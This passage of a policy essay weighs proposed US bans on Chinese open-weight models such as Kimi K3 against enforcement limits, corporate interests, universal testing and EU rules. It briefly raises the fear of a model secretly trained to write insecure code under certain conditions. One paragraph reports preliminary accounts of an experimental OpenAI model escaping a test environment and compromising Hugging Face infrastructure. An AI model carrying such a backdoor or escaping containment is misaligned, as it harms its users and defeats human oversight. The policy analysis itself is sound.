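That friendliness came under strain within weeks. On 16 July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters that scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost far less than comparable models, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026). Four days later, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported signs that the administration could ban the most advanced Chinese models. Parts of the government had already tried to impose de facto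 bans on foreign open models. Reddy had asked in 2023 what would happen if a company outside the United States posted a model on Hugging Face. By July 2026 officials were seriously discussing that question, which was now mostly about Chinese companies.

Supporters of restrictions worry about dependence on Chinese models, misuse and hidden flaws. Senator Cotton's office complains in a letter that American companies increasingly rely on Chinese models, and presents this as part of a deliberate Chinese strategy to spread its AI around the world. Cotton wants customers everywhere to build on American models so that the United States can set the standards. According to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, Kimi K3 alarmed national security officials because it writes sophisticated code, costs little, lacks guardrails and is free for anyone to download. Supporters also fear that a Chinese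 developer could secretly train a model to write insecure code under certain conditions. Running the model on an American server keeps the user's data out of China but would not remove such a flaw.

The main argument against a ban is that it would be hard to enforce. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* says that downloadable weights could make an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce. Closed models are easier to restrict. Lambert and Xu (2026), in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, mention that in June the government barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's most advanced models, which it could do by dealing with a single company. Nobody can restrict Kimi K3 this way, because Moonshot can't recall the downloaded copies.

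The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, asks how a ban would apply to an American company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers, to a Chinese model that an American start-up has improved, or to a derivative later hosted in Europe. Reddy raised essentially the same questions in 2023 about fine-tuned versions and foreign companies. Her company's Smaug models are an example of the second case.

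"Nearly impossible" is too strong, though, because how well a ban works depends on its purpose. According to New York Times reporting summarised by The Decoder, officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a prohibition on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. Such measures would work quite well against dependence, because most banks, hospitals and software companies would follow legal advice and drop a sanctioned model within weeks, even if it was still available through file-sharing. The measures would do almost nothing about misuse, which is the most frightening argument for a ban, because a rule against downloading the software would not deter a criminal who plans to break into a company's network.

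It could even make defence harder. According to preliminary accounts cited by the Atlantic Council, an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which then ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own systems to investigate the breach. One incident doesn't prove much, but this one counts against the view that closed American models are the safe choice and open Chinese ones are the threat.

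Some opponents of a ban saw regulatory capture behind it, since Axios expected a ban to lock in the dominance of OpenAI and Anthropic. The two companies' public positions don't fit this very well. Anthropic stated that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. It did not sign the industry letter of 24 July defending open weights, whose backers included Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, preferred targeted controls based on a model's abilities and the risk of misuse, as TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) reported. OpenAI later signed a letter against regulating open-weight models. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* points out that the letter's supporters had interests of their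 own, since Microsoft and Google sell access to open models and many of the other backers would like to weaken OpenAI and Anthropic.

The main alternative to a ban is to test every model. Just Security's article against a ban proposes testing all models, Chinese or American, for risks involving cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control, and says that access to the American market could depend on passing. This would be fairer than a ban by nationality and better aimed at the danger. It is also almost exactly the system that Reddy wrongly thought Biden had ordered, and her questions about enforcement apply to it too. A model that failed would still be available on the internet. The EU already claims authority over any developer, wherever based, that offers a model in Europe, and it counts uploading the weights to a public repository as offering the model. That gives the EU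 some leverage over a company like Moonshot, which wants European customers, but very little over a developer that only gives its weights away.

The administration shelved its harsher options for now after Silicon Valley objected, and the White House reportedly favours bans on particular models over a blanket ban. Abacus.AI went ahead and launched its Smaug line in September. But even if officials banned only Kimi K3, they would have to decide whether the ban covers Smaug Agentic, Abacus.AI's modified version of that model. If American officials borrowed the EU's one-third test, a lightly fine-tuned model would still count as Moonshot's. Smaug Agentic would then fall under the US ban, although the same test spares Reddy's company most of the paperwork in Europe.
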